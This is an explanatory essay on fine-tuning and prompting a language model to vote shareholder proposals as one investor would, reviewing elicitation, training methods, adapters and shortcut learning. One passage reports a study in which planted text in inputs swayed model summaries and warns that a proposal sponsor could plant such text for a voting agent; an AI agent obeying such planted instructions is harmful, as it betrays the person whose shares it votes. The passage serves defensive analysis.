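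Unusual proposals are still worth writing because they separate considerations that usually vary together. Dawes describes how the Denver police chose new ammunition in the 1970s. Experts rated the available bullets, and the risk of serious injury was almost perfectly correlated with the risk to bystanders. Nobody could have learned from a person's choices among those bullets which risk worried them more. Including an invented bullet that was high on one risk and low on the other would have shown it.

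### Collecting the votes

The developer should choose the test set before Calder votes on anything, assigning each subject and each company entirely to training or to testing. A random split afterwards could put variants of the same designed proposal in both sets. If the agent trains on the share-issue proposal and the test contains the same text with a different board recommendation, it may pass by recognising the text. The test set should include ordinary proposals in realistic proportions and a good number in which principles conflict, including some minimal pairs, which differ in only one feature.

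Calder then reads the proposals in random order. For each one she votes, gives a reason in a sentence or two, and rates her confidence. The ratings show which votes reflect a firm principle and which were nearly a coin flip. The developer should show her some proposals again a week or two later to see how often she gives the same answer.

If the full exercise comes to 150 proposals at two minutes each, it will take her five hours. *Choice Vectors* (Watson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested a much quicker method, in which twenty people each answered about ten questions by choosing between two statements on style or morals. This usually took under three minutes in total. An earlier version of the system asked for the same information in conversation, and about a fifth of users gave up after a few exchanges.

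For some participants, the researchers also collected a few texts the person liked and a few they disliked. They ran both sets of texts through a small language model, recorded the numbers it computed internally, and took the average difference between the sets. Adding that difference to the model's internal numbers later pushed its writing towards what the person liked, without changing its weights. Between 70% and 85% of participants thought the adjusted text was closer to their stated preference.

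Watson and colleagues call these results indicative, and the results concern tone, not votes. Ten answers are too few to separate even the effects in the 16-proposal design, but the format could still suit a first pass over Calder's principles. Watson and colleagues also found that the model's general safety training sometimes overrode the personal adjustment. A voting agent could fall back on the model's default in the same way on politically charged proposals.

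People may vote differently when their votes have no consequences. Calder might skim a simulated proposal that she would have read properly at a real meeting. She might also oppose a huge pay package on principle in a simulation, but let it through in a real vote if her own shares stood to fall. The two-hour interviews described earlier suggest a similar problem, since they didn't improve predictions of how people played games for real money, even when combined with survey answers.

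The gap is probably smaller for shareholder votes than for purchases, because a small investor's real vote almost never changes the result either. Calder's simulated votes also have some consequences, since the agent will use them to decide how to vote her shares. It would help to tell her this and to state in each proposal what it would cost her. Watson and colleagues found that concrete scenes produced more consistent answers than abstract questions and brought stated preferences closer to observed ones. The best check is to include proposals Calder is about to vote on and compare her simulated votes with her real ones.

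### Choosing the next proposal

Once Calder has cast some votes, her answers to many of the remaining proposals will be predictable, so software can select the proposal whose answer is likely to provide the most information. Suppose three rules still fit her votes: she supports disclosure proposals (probability 0.5), any politically charged proposal (0.25), or only politically charged disclosure proposals (0.25).

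Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no answer with probability *p* of being yes carries

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, which is 1 when the two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. If Calder follows her rule without mistakes, the calculation for three candidate proposals is:

| Next proposal | Rules that predict a vote for | Chance of a vote for | Expected information |
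|---|---|---|---|
| Publish lobbying costs | All three | 1 | 0 bits |
| Publish the auditor's fees | Disclosure | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Ban political donations | Politically charged | 0.25 | 0.81 bits |

The software should ask about the auditor's fees. If she votes for them, only the disclosure rule remains. If she votes against them, two rules remain, and her vote on the donation ban will decide between them.

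Mistakes make Calder's answers less informative. If she votes against her own rule 10% of the time, the chance that she votes for the auditor's-fees proposal is still 0.5, but *H*(0.1) = 0.47 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty is about whether she made a mistake, so the proposal is worth 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The ban is worth 0.41 bits, and the lobbying proposal is still worth nothing.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested such methods on simulated people who chose between pairs of cases. Choosing questions by expected information worked better than choosing them at random when the simulated people erred mainly on close calls, or when their preferences varied only slightly. It worked no better, and sometimes worse, when preferences changed drastically partway through and the cases had many features, because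 the later questions were based on outdated answers.

It also lost its advantage when the software assumed a very different kind of rule from the one the simulated person used. In one case, the person followed a short series of yes-or-no questions, while the software looked for a weighted sum. Calder's principles read much like such a series. The first question is whether the proposal limits a large holder, and if it doesn't, the second is whether it binds management. If none of the three rules in the example above were hers, the software would efficiently narrow them down to a wrong one.

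Those simulations involved no real people, so it is unknown how often the conditions hold for real voters. A cautious developer would first collect votes on the 32 combinations, then choose perhaps thirty more proposals, most by expected information and a few at random to catch rules nobody had listed. The proposals chosen by expected information shouldn't go into the test set, because they overrepresent cases where the software's predictions were uncertain.

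### Votes that a model invents

After a hundred proposals Calder will have had enough, and the developer may want two thousand. It is tempting to give a language model her written principles and have it vote on the rest in her name. These invented votes cost almost nothing, but they record what the labelling model thinks she would do. (Models can supply invented arguments too, as in an ETH Zurich study that the next section covers.)

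The labelling model's defaults do more harm than random mistakes would, because they bias the labels in the same direction every time. Random mistakes would mostly make training noisier, and a large record might average them out. Calder, for example, has not decided about proposals that join disclosure to a binding target. If the labelling model is biased towards environmental targets and approves all two hundred such proposals in the invented record, an agent trained on that record will confidently approve them too, even though Calder asked the agent to consult her.

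If invented votes get into the test set, they also hide how often the agent disagrees with Calder. Suppose the labelling model agrees with Calder on 80% of proposals, and the trained agent agrees with the labelling model on 90%. If their errors are unrelated, the agent matches Calder when it copies a correct label or departs from a wrong one. That happens 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, but the developer would report 90%.

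An assumption of 80% may be generous. The Stanford students' agents, which also worked from what a person had told them, managed only 62%.

Goldberg's result doesn't clearly support invented votes. His formulas were more reliable than the psychologists they modelled, but he fitted each one to a single psychologist's verdicts on dozens or hundreds of cases. A labelling model that has only a page of principles has no such record to learn from, so its votes can be perfectly consistent and still follow a rule that isn't Calder's.

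There is very little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 on votes invented for a single person. Watson and colleagues come closest. They discuss letting a model generate its own training signal from what it has learned about a user, and warn that the signal could drift away from what the user wants, but they don't test this experimentally. A useful experiment would train one agent on a hundred of a person's real votes and another on the same hundred plus two thousand invented ones, then compare both agents' votes with real votes the person had held back.

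Until somebody runs it, invented votes are easiest to defend on proposals where one principle clearly applies and no other conflicts with it. The developer should label them as invented, keep them out of the test set, and have Calder check a random sample. If she checks 50 and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below about 6%. Where principles conflict, the developer would do better to use a model's predictions to choose which proposals to show her.

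## Fine-tuning a model on one person's votes

Once Ruth Calder has voted on about a hundred proposals, a developer can use her votes to change a model's weights. For example, she voted for the share-issue proposal. Suppose that before training, the model gives "for" a probability of 30% and "against" 70%, because raising money is usually a matter for management. Every training method is meant to increase that 30%, but each does so in a different way.

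### One vote through each method

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model the proposal together with Calder's answer and makes that answer more probable. Training reduces a number called the loss, which for a bare vote is

*L* = −log *p*(her vote)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.20 when the model gives her vote a probability of 30%, 0.51 at 60% and 0 at 100%. Software calculates which way to change each weight to lower the loss, changes the weights slightly, and repeats. The push towards her vote is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it, so a vote at 95% gets a fourteenth of the push that a vote at 30% gets.

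Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss adds up over every token in the training answer. If the answer is a forty-word reason followed by a vote, nearly all of the loss comes from the wording of the reason. The model can then reduce its loss a good deal by learning to match that wording, while its votes improve very little.

Preference optimisation trains on a pair of answers, one chosen and one rejected. For the share issue, the chosen answer is "for" and the rejected one is "against". The best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and uses the loss

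*L* = −log σ( β × [ log( *p*(chosen) / *p*₀(chosen) ) − log( *p*(rejected) / *p*₀(rejected) ) ] )

Here *p* is the probability under the model being trained, *p*₀ is the probability under the frozen copy, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracketed term is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves "for" from 30% to 60%, the bracketed term becomes log(0.6/0.3) − log(0.4/0.7) = 1.25. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss falls only to 0.63. A small β therefore lets the model move far from its starting point before the training signal weakens.

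With only two possible votes, the rejected answer adds no information, because raising the probability of "for" already lowers that of "against". DPO does weight the votes differently from SFT, because at the start of training it adjusts the model equally strongly on every vote, including those the starting model already had right. DPO makes more sense when the two answers are longer texts that give different reasons. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) doesn't use the frozen copy, and adds to the SFT loss a penalty that shrinks as the odds of the chosen answer rise above those of the rejected one.

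In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model has to produce answers of its own. It reads the proposal and writes several, each with a short argument and a vote. In the simplest version, an answer earns a reward of 1 if its vote matches Calder's and 0 if it doesn't. Software then converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and two of them vote for the proposal, as the person did. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Training makes every token of the two matching answers more probable, including the tokens of their arguments, and every token of the other two less probable. If only one answer had matched, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others would have had −0.58 each, so training reinforces a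 matching answer more strongly when matches are rare.

If all four answers match, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The same happens if all four are wrong. Either way, the group teaches the model nothing about how Calder votes. That hardly matters for proposals the model always gets right, but the proposals it always gets wrong are the ones where Calder differs most from the model default. A group of *G* answers, each with probability *p* of matching, contains both kinds with probability

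1 − *p*ᴳ − (1 − *p*)ᴳ

With four answers per group, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is 75% when *p*, the model's chance of voting correctly, is 0.3, but only 19% when *p* is 0.05. Doubling the group to eight raises the 19% to 34%. SFT doesn't have this problem, because it changes the model most on the votes the model rarely gets right. A developer can therefore run SFT until the model gets most votes right at least occasionally, then switch to GRPO.

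### The ETH Zurich experiment

The fullest test of these methods on individuals comes from ETH Zurich. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained a separate model for each of 39 people and six political parties:

| | Swiss candidates | German parties | US respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 18 | 6 | 21 |
| Source of answers | smartvote, a voting-advice website (2023) | Wahl-O-Mat, a similar website (2021–2025) | American National Election Studies (2020) |
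| Possible answers | Yes, no | Yes, neutral, no | Yes, neutral, no |
| Training questions | 48 | 646 to 760 | 67 |
| Test questions | 12, one per topic | 30, from a different questionnaire | 12, chosen at random |

The Swiss candidates are the closest to Calder because each is an individual with a few dozen yes-or-no answers. The prompt gave only a nationality, so any other information about the person had to come from training the model on their answers.

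Questionnaires record what people answered but not why. For the Swiss and American questions, a larger model therefore wrote several arguments for and against each policy, and Berdoz and colleagues used these as the reasons in SFT. The German data already contained the parties' own comments. In the GRPO stage, the model wrote eight answers to a question, and each earned

*R* = 0.25 × format + 0.01 × length + 1 × correct

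Format is the number of markers (out of four) that the model put in the right place around its reasoning and its answer. Length is minus the number of tokens by which the reasoning missed a target. Correct is 1 if the answer matches the person's and 0 otherwise. Perfect formatting therefore adds as much to the reward as a correct answer, and missing the target length by 100 tokens lowers it as much as a wrong answer. Even when all eight votes are right, the group trains the model to hit the target length, because the lengths still differ and dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages.

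Berdoz and colleagues scored the agents mainly by macro-F1, which penalises an agent for ignoring the rarer answer. For "yes", precision (*P*) is the share of the agent's yes answers that match the person's, and recall (*R*) is the share of the person's yes answers that the agent matched. The F1 score combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. Suppose a candidate answered yes to eight of the twelve test questions and the agent always says yes. They agree on 67% of the questions, but macro-F1 is only 0.40, or 40%, because F1 is 0.80 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

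These are the results, in per cent, for three models that anyone can download:

| Model and data | Past answers in prompt | ORPO | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swiss | 56.0 | 43.5 | 63.4 | 55.1 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, Swiss | 60.5 | 23.9 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 65.1 |
| Magistral 24B, Swiss | 66.2 | 23.3 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, German | 28.2 | 43.3 | 49.0 | 37.3 | 52.5 |
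| Qwen3 8B, German | 26.2 | 25.3 | 42.9 | 31.4 | 49.4 |
| Magistral 24B, German | 26.2 | 24.7 | 51.9 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, US | 23.2 | 34.8 | 42.8 | 34.6 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, US | 23.2 | 27.0 | 35.1 | 31.5 | 38.4 |
| Magistral 24B, US | 19.2 | 24.3 | 39.2 | 43.8 | 45.4 |

Random answers would score 50 on the Swiss data and 33.3 on the other two. SFT followed by GRPO did best in eight of the nine rows, and in seven of them GRPO alone did worse than SFT alone. That is consistent with the problem with uniform groups, although the combination also had twice as many training steps as either method alone. The best American score, 45.4, corresponds to an agreement rate of 62.3%.

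ORPO's scores seem too low to reflect how well the method can work. An agent that always gave each Swiss candidate's most common training answer would have scored 37.4, well above the score of about 23 that ORPO reached with two of the models. Many of those two models' answers may not have been in a usable form. Berdoz and colleagues took the ORPO settings from earlier work and did not tune them.

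The comparison with prompting matters most for Calder, but its result is weaker than the table suggests. For the strongest model, fine-tuning improved the Swiss score from 66.2 to 70.7. Berdoz and colleagues made 36 such comparisons, and this one is not statistically significant after correcting for that number. The agreement rate rose from 71.4% to 73.9%, which falls just short of significance even without the correction. The tests also compare eight repeated runs on the same candidates and questions, so they don't show whether the gain would appear for other people.

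The prompt contained only the candidate's answers on the same topic as the test question, about four of the 48, while the fine-tuned model had trained on all of them. Forty-eight short questions with one-word answers fit easily into a prompt, so a fairer baseline would have been simple to run. On the German and American data, the prompted models scored below random guessing, which suggests that the baseline wasn't working properly. In two pairs of models, both models have the same prompting scores and margins of error, possibly because of a copying mistake.

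No baseline guessed a candidate's answers from those of their party colleagues, either. Politicians mostly stick to the party line, so an agent could do well on the Swiss test by inferring the candidate's party. That wouldn't help an agent vote as Calder does, because she has no party.

### Where the agents went wrong

Neutral answers were the hardest to predict. Among the 21 American respondents, the correlation between how often someone answered "neutral" and how often the agent matched them was −0.68. Removing the neutral answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's agreement rate from 59.2% to 71.4%. Berdoz and colleagues point out that people say "neutral" when they are unsure, don't want to commit themselves, or worry about how an answer will look. The converted data also counted "about half the time" as neutral, and no single rule predicts answers with so many different meanings. Calder's undecided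 cases would pose the same problem if the developer trained on them as a third kind of vote.

On the Swiss data, agents for left-wing candidates also scored clearly higher than those for candidates in the centre and on the right. Language models often lean left in tests of their political views, so the model's default lean is an obvious possible explanation.

To test this, Berdoz and colleagues reversed every answer of every Swiss candidate and trained new agents on the result. Reversal turns a left-wing profile into a roughly right-wing one but leaves it exactly as consistent as before. If only the model's political lean mattered, the two sides should have swapped scores. Scores for left-wing candidates fell to about the right's original level, but scores for right-wing candidates rose without reaching the left's original level. This suggests that the direction of someone's views affects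 how well a model learns them, and that something else holds back the agents on the right. Berdoz and colleagues propose that left-wing profiles may be inherently easier to learn. That is hard to reconcile with the fall in the left's scores after reversal, and with six candidates in each group, the remaining gap could be chance.

On a map of Swiss politics, agents for right-wing candidates landed to the left of the people they represented, while agents for the left and the centre landed to the right and were more conservative. The expected overall drift to the left did not appear. Random mistakes would produce part of this pattern, because reversing a few answers of someone with strong views nearly always moves them towards the middle. But random mistakes would less easily explain why the centrists moved too. The map probably understates these shifts, because the agents' positions combined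 predictions for the 12 test questions with the candidates' real answers to the other 48.

A further experiment varied the invented arguments used in SFT, with one set arguing for and against each policy from a progressive point of view and another from a conservative one. Progressive arguments made the agents for right-wing candidates much worse, and conservative arguments hurt the agents for left-wing candidates less severely. Neither set consistently helped the agents for candidates on its own side. The votes were the same each time, so the damage came from the invented reasons. A developer who lets a model write Calder's reasons runs the same risk. The model might explain her vote against the plastic-bottle ban by arguing that plastic does little harm, which was never her reason. The obvious remedy is to train on the reasons she gives herself, which the next section covers.

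The agents' reasoning was usually coherent, with some odd exceptions. One agent, trained on a left-wing Swiss politician, opposed new nuclear power stations because they might contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Another supported same-sex marriage, then brought up the unrelated need for areas free of street prostitution. GRPO would reward both answers in full as long as the votes matched.

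When Berdoz and colleagues varied the share of available German training questions they used from 10% to 100%, accuracy rose with more questions for every party except the liberal FDP, whose positions may have shifted over the period. It rose most for the far-right AfD, presumably because that party's positions are furthest from the model's own. This is probably the study's best evidence for fine-tuning, because it suggests that training can overcome the model's default positions if there are enough votes, in this case several hundred.

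### The Brazilian study and what followed

Earlier work had fine-tuned models on political choices without giving each person their own model. One example is Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo's 2024 study, an attempt to have models stand in for voters. It is the first chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a public website chose between pairs of proposals from the candidates' programmes. They made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals, or about 33 per volunteer.

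The researchers fine-tuned each model on the choices of half the participants, with a description of the person's age, sex, education, location and politics in the prompt. They had it predict the other half's choices from their descriptions alone. LLaMA-2 7B got 76.7% right, and three other models got about 70%. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat a rule that always picked the proposal from the candidate on the participant's side of politics. The models also got 65% to 77% right when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule can't choose between them.

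These figures measure how well a model can guess strangers' views from their demographics. The study doesn't show that a model can learn one person's principles, since two people with the same description would get the same predictions. Accuracy was also higher for participants who were on the left or had been to college.

Without fine-tuning, the study's models always chose whichever proposal came first. To counter this, the researchers put every pair into the training data in both orders. Even so, some of the fine-tuned models chose the same proposal in both orders less than 70% of the time. Calder's agent could have the same bias, so its developer should vary whether "for" or "against" comes first in the prompt and check that the agent's vote doesn't change.

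The study also reports that fine-tuning reproduced the whole group's preferences better than adding information to the prompt did. But the added information was a summary of the favourite candidate's programme and included none of the participant's own choices, so this result doesn't show how well an agent would do with Calder's votes in its prompt.

This line of work has since moved away from agents that vote for individuals. In the thesis's second chapter, agents represent members of the Swiss parliament. Software organises each member's votes, speeches and documents into a searchable network, which the agent consults through its prompt, without fine-tuning. Each agent receives the member's actual vote and writes a statement explaining the position. It doesn't decide how to vote, because Gudiño-Rosero considers it "highly unrealistic" that a lawmaker would let an agent vote alone on national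 matters.

In the third chapter, models that summarised a group's opinions also had to read one planted text, such as an order to favour a certain policy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the planted text changed which side the summary took in 57.9% of cases, and in 20.2% even with the best combination of defences. Any voting agent faces the same danger. Calder's agent has to read whatever a proposal's sponsor has written, so a sponsor could plant similar text there.

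Gudiño-Rosero suggests that citizens could control the models, data and code behind their own agents. If that proves too hard to govern, he suggests that agents could instead use public records to represent elected politicians, and support decisions without making them. He also worries that people who trust their agents will stop trying to understand what they are voting on.

### Low-rank adapters

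Nearly all of these experiments changed the model through a small add-on called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. A typical one in a model with seven billion weights has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves this matrix, *W*₀, as it is and trains a correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + *s* × *A* × *B*

*A* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, *B* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns, and *s* is a fixed scaling factor. The product of *A* and *B* is a correction as large as the original matrix, built from far fewer numbers. With the rank *r* set to 8, *A* and *B* contain 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the original matrix. A correction of this rank can change the matrix's output in only eight independent directions, but the developer can store Calder's adapter as a small file and attach it to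 the same model that everybody else uses.

The adapter is small compared with the model, but large compared with the data one person supplies. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rank-64 adapter attached to all seven matrices in one layer of Mistral 7B contains 5.2 million numbers. The model has 32 layers, so one person's adapter contains about 168 million. The ETH Zurich agents used rank 32, which by the same arithmetic gives about 84 million numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, while each Swiss candidate supplied 48 yes-or-no answers.

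### A private adapter or a shared model

A private adapter has to learn the task as well as the person's preferences. Calder's would have to learn what shareholder proposals look like, what form an answer should take, and how she weighs disclosure against management's freedom. It could learn most of this from other people's votes.

In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) measured how much such adapters have in common. They trained separate adapters for many users and found the 32 directions (out of 4,096) that best described the changes in one group's adapters. Those directions also accounted for 54% to 68% of the change in the adapters of people outside the group, compared with 0.8% for random directions, so a good part of a personal adapter is evidently shared across users.

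The paper's own system, LINEUP, uses this overlap. It learns a bank of 32 small adapters from many users, then keeps them fixed. When a new user asks a question, the system uses their history to pick candidates from the bank and the question to choose and weight four of them. It then adds a correction controlled by eight numbers, which are the only part it trains for that user. The private adapter in the same comparison has 4.19 million trainable numbers.

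The tests used a benchmark of personalised tasks, none of which involved voting. The results for two of them, in per cent correct, were:

| Method | Choosing a user's tag for a film | Choosing a user's category for a news article |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no personal information | 47.0 | 78.3 |
| Shared model with past records in the prompt | 55.2 | 81.7 |
| Private adapter | 61.9 | 80.1 |
| LINEUP | 64.5 | 82.2 |

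The eight numbers contributed only about one point of LINEUP's score on films. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right shared components, and with randomly chosen candidates the score dropped to 49.7%. LINEUP reads the user's history every time it answers, so it has much more information about someone than eight numbers could hold. Even with a single past record, it scored 80.6% on the news task, against 79.3% for a private adapter.

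Li, Jin and colleagues tested something closer to voting. They predicted people's answers to unseen survey questions after training on about 20 to 40 of their answers. Their method first trains one adapter on everybody's answers, then breaks it down into its main directions. For each person, it learns a small table that strengthens, weakens or mixes those directions, plus one new direction of the person's own. That takes about 2% as many numbers as a private adapter. These are the agreement rates, in per cent, with Mistral 7B as the base model for everything except the last column:

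| Survey | One adapter for everybody | Private adapter on top | Small personal correction | GPT-5 with five past answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and leadership | 65.5 | 67.3 | 68.8 | 63.8 |
| Trust in science | 70.7 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 70.0 |
| Family and relationships | 56.8 | 63.7 | 65.4 | 61.7 |
| Economic inequality | 47.1 | 49.3 | 49.9 | 52.1 |
| General Social Survey | 43.4 | 43.2 | 46.1 | 51.1 |

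The small correction beat the private adapter on all five surveys, though the difference was negligible on trust in science. Personal training helped a lot on some subjects and hardly at all on others. On the General Social Survey, a different kind of shared adapter that used no personal information reached 56.5% and beat every personalised method.

Another option is to put information about the person in the prompt and fine-tune a shared model to use it. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) describes such a model, which predicts how a participant will vote in an election from their survey answers. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) includes a version in which every training example comes with other examples from the same user. It also studies a network that generates an adapter directly from a user's data. In *Unlocking Latent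 Personalization in LLMs* (2026), an encoder condenses a few interactions into a short numerical profile, which steers a shared adapter.

All the shared designs need other people's data, and the results above come from settings where many people did the same task. A developer working only for Calder has no such data. The voting records that fund managers publish could supply it, since they cover thousands of real proposals. A model trained on them would learn the subject without using any of her votes. It would also learn how institutions usually vote, and would probably vote that way where her own record gave no guidance.

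A shared model with her votes in the prompt is also easier to update. If she deletes a vote she regrets, the agent will stop using it the next time it runs. The developer would have to retrain a private adapter to make the same change.

### When fine-tuning is worth it

None of these studies compared a fine-tuned agent with the obvious alternative, a leading model with the person's whole voting record and written principles in its prompt. The prompts contained about four past answers in Zurich, five in the survey experiment and a party programme in Brazil. Most of the fine-tuned models were small enough for a university to afford to train. GPT-5 still beat the personal adapters on two of the five surveys, and newer models are stronger. A hundred short proposals with Calder's votes and reasons would take perhaps 15,000 tokens, which fits in any current model's context window.

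A developer with a hundred of her votes should therefore start with the prompt. She has few principles and can state most of them, so the model has little to infer from examples. Fine-tuning becomes more attractive if the prompted agent keeps reverting to the model's default despite clear instructions, as might happen on politically charged proposals. It also makes sense for someone with many hundreds of votes and a pattern they can't put into words. The German parties had that much data, and the one furthest from the model's default gained the most from fine-tuning. Cost or privacy could also be reasons to fine-tune, since a small fine-tuned model can run on her own computer.

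With a few dozen votes, the main danger is overfitting, which means learning the particular examples instead of what they have in common. Forty-eight yes-or-no votes contain at most 48 bits of information, and an adapter with millions of numbers can store them all. The ETH Zurich training ran for 800 steps of eight examples in the SFT stage, so each of a Swiss candidate's 48 answers came up about 133 times, with varying arguments. The agents still did better than chance on new questions, probably because the base model had already learned which political opinions tend to go together and training only had to find the right cluster. Calder's principles don't match a familiar political camp, so her agent would get less help from the base model and might well memorise more.

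To test how easily an adapter memorises, the developer can shuffle Calder's votes among the proposals at random and train on the result. If the adapter fits the shuffled votes about as well as the real ones, its perfect score on the training set is not evidence that it has learned Calder's principles. To limit memorisation, the developer can use a low rank, make only a few passes through the data, and stop when the loss on a few held-out votes begins to rise. Because there are so few votes, it is better to train five times, holding out a different fifth each time, and choose the settings that do best on average on the held-out votes.

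The prompted agent should go through the same rotation. If the fine-tuned agent then wins by only two votes in a hundred, the difference could easily be luck, and Calder would be better off with the prompted agent, which she can read and correct.

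## Why the same votes can teach different rules, and what written reasons add

Even if an agent learns a real pattern in Ruth Calder's votes instead of just memorising them, it may learn a rule she doesn't hold. Here are ten of her votes. The board backed the last five proposals because they would turn its current plans into binding rules. Calder opposed them because management might need to change those plans.

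| Proposal | Called a report | Disclosure that does not bind management | Board opposed | Calder's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on political donations | Yes | Yes | Yes | For |
| Report on lobbying costs | Yes | Yes | Yes | For |
| Report on the auditor's fees | Yes | Yes | Yes | For |
| Report on injuries at work | Yes | Yes | Yes | For |
| Report on water use | Yes | Yes | Yes | For |
| Build the next factory in Spain | No | No | No | Against |
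| Close the Leeds warehouse | No | No | No | Against |
| Sell the furniture division | No | No | No | Against |
| Sell no drinks in plastic bottles after 2029 | No | No | No | Against |
| Spend 5% of revenue on research | No | No | No | Against |

At least three rules fit all ten votes:

- **Report rule:** vote for anything called a report.
- **Disclosure rule:** vote for disclosure that does not bind management.
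- **Board rule:** vote for whatever the board opposes.

Only the disclosure rule is Calder's. Suppose the board supports a new proposal to publish the names of all suppliers, and the proposal doesn't contain the word "report". Calder would vote for it, but an agent that had learned the report rule or the board rule would vote against it.

The training methods described earlier can't distinguish these rules using the ten votes. An agent following any of them could give each of Calder's votes a probability near 100%, so its loss in supervised fine-tuning would be close to zero, and it would get full reward in GRPO. The 32 designed proposals would rule out the board rule, because the developer varied the board's position. They would rule out the report rule only if the developer had also varied the titles, and nobody can list every feature of a text.

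### Shortcuts

Researchers call something like the report rule a shortcut, meaning a pattern that holds in the training data but may fail later. *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, by Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), shows how strong a shortcut can become. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an openly available model, on facts from Wikipedia, and gave each kind of fact its own sentence structure. Facts about countries always had one grammatical pattern, for instance, and facts about genres had another. They then asked for the same facts in other wordings. These are the shares of correct completions:

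| Model size (weights) | Usual structure | Usual structure, key words replaced by opposites | Structure from another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

Reversing the meaning of key words hardly changed the answers, but borrowing another sentence structure roughly halved the scores. The largest model did no better than the smallest. The setup probably exaggerates the problem, because the sentences expressed only an association between two things, so their structure was often the best clue to which fact the model should supply. Results on more ordinary data were mixed. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 fell from 0.85 to 0.48 on judging the sentiment of short messages, but Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, fell only from 0.84 to 0.81 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

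Calder's record could easily contain this kind of shortcut. If a language model drafts the simulated proposals, it may open every disclosure motion with "The company shall publish each year". The agent could then learn to approve any proposal that opens with those words.

### How often a feature appears, and how easy it is to learn

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, give a formula for how far a shortcut shifts a prediction. In terms of Calder's votes, it is

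log-odds of "for" = log-odds from the content + log( share of "for" votes with the feature / share of "against" votes with the feature )

The odds are the probability of "for" divided by the probability of "against". Suppose Calder has cast 50 votes for and 50 against, and "report" appears in the titles of 40 proposals she supported and 10 she opposed. That is 80% of the proposals she supported and 20% of those she opposed, so the word multiplies the odds by four. If the agent would give "for" a 50% probability based on the content alone, the word in the title raises it to 80%, and a 10% probability would rise to 31%.

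In the table of ten votes, the shares are 1 and 0, so the ratio is infinite and the formula puts no limit on the word's effect. If Calder also supported one disclosure motion without "report" in the title and opposed one binding motion with it, the shares would become 5/6 and 1/6, and the word would multiply the odds by only five. The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the title and the content are unrelated among proposals that got the same vote, and that the model has learned the statistics of its training data exactly.

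A developer who already suspects a particular shortcut can correct for it without retraining the agent. Another model rewrites each new proposal with and without the word "report", and the software averages the agent's two probabilities. In the 50% example, these are 80% and 20%, which average to 50%. Matton and colleagues tested methods of this kind on two text-classification benchmarks with six models, and report that their best version often performed nearly as well as models trained on balanced data.

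Fine-tuning may make the problem worse. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models used frequency patterns in their training data to decide whether one statement follows from another, and relied on these patterns more after fine-tuning.

Simple rules are also easier to learn than complicated ones. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026), the small model BabyBERTa needed thousands of example sentences to learn a rule about word order, but only a few hundred to learn a simpler rule. An agent can follow the report rule by noticing one word, but to follow Calder's rule it has to judge whether shareholders lack the information and whether the proposal restricts management's choices.

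However, a large model starts with far more knowledge than BabyBERTa and already has some concept of disclosure. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* suggests that training favours values that come up often and that a model can apply directly to what it observes. It adds, more tentatively, that a value common in the original training text may be easy to learn because the model only has to connect to something it already knows. This is conjecture, and it supports two different predictions in Calder's case. The agent might learn to respond to the word "report" because the word is directly visible, or to disclosure itself because it will have read a great deal about corporate disclosure.

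### When the model's defaults fill the gaps

When the votes don't settle a question, the agent may fall back on the model default. The clearest voting experiment on this compares the delegate and trustee roles introduced earlier. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent biographies of 100 American voters. Four models then voted on these people's behalf on ten contested subjects, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and free trade. Each subject appeared in two opposite phrasings. The models worked from prompts alone, without fine-tuning.

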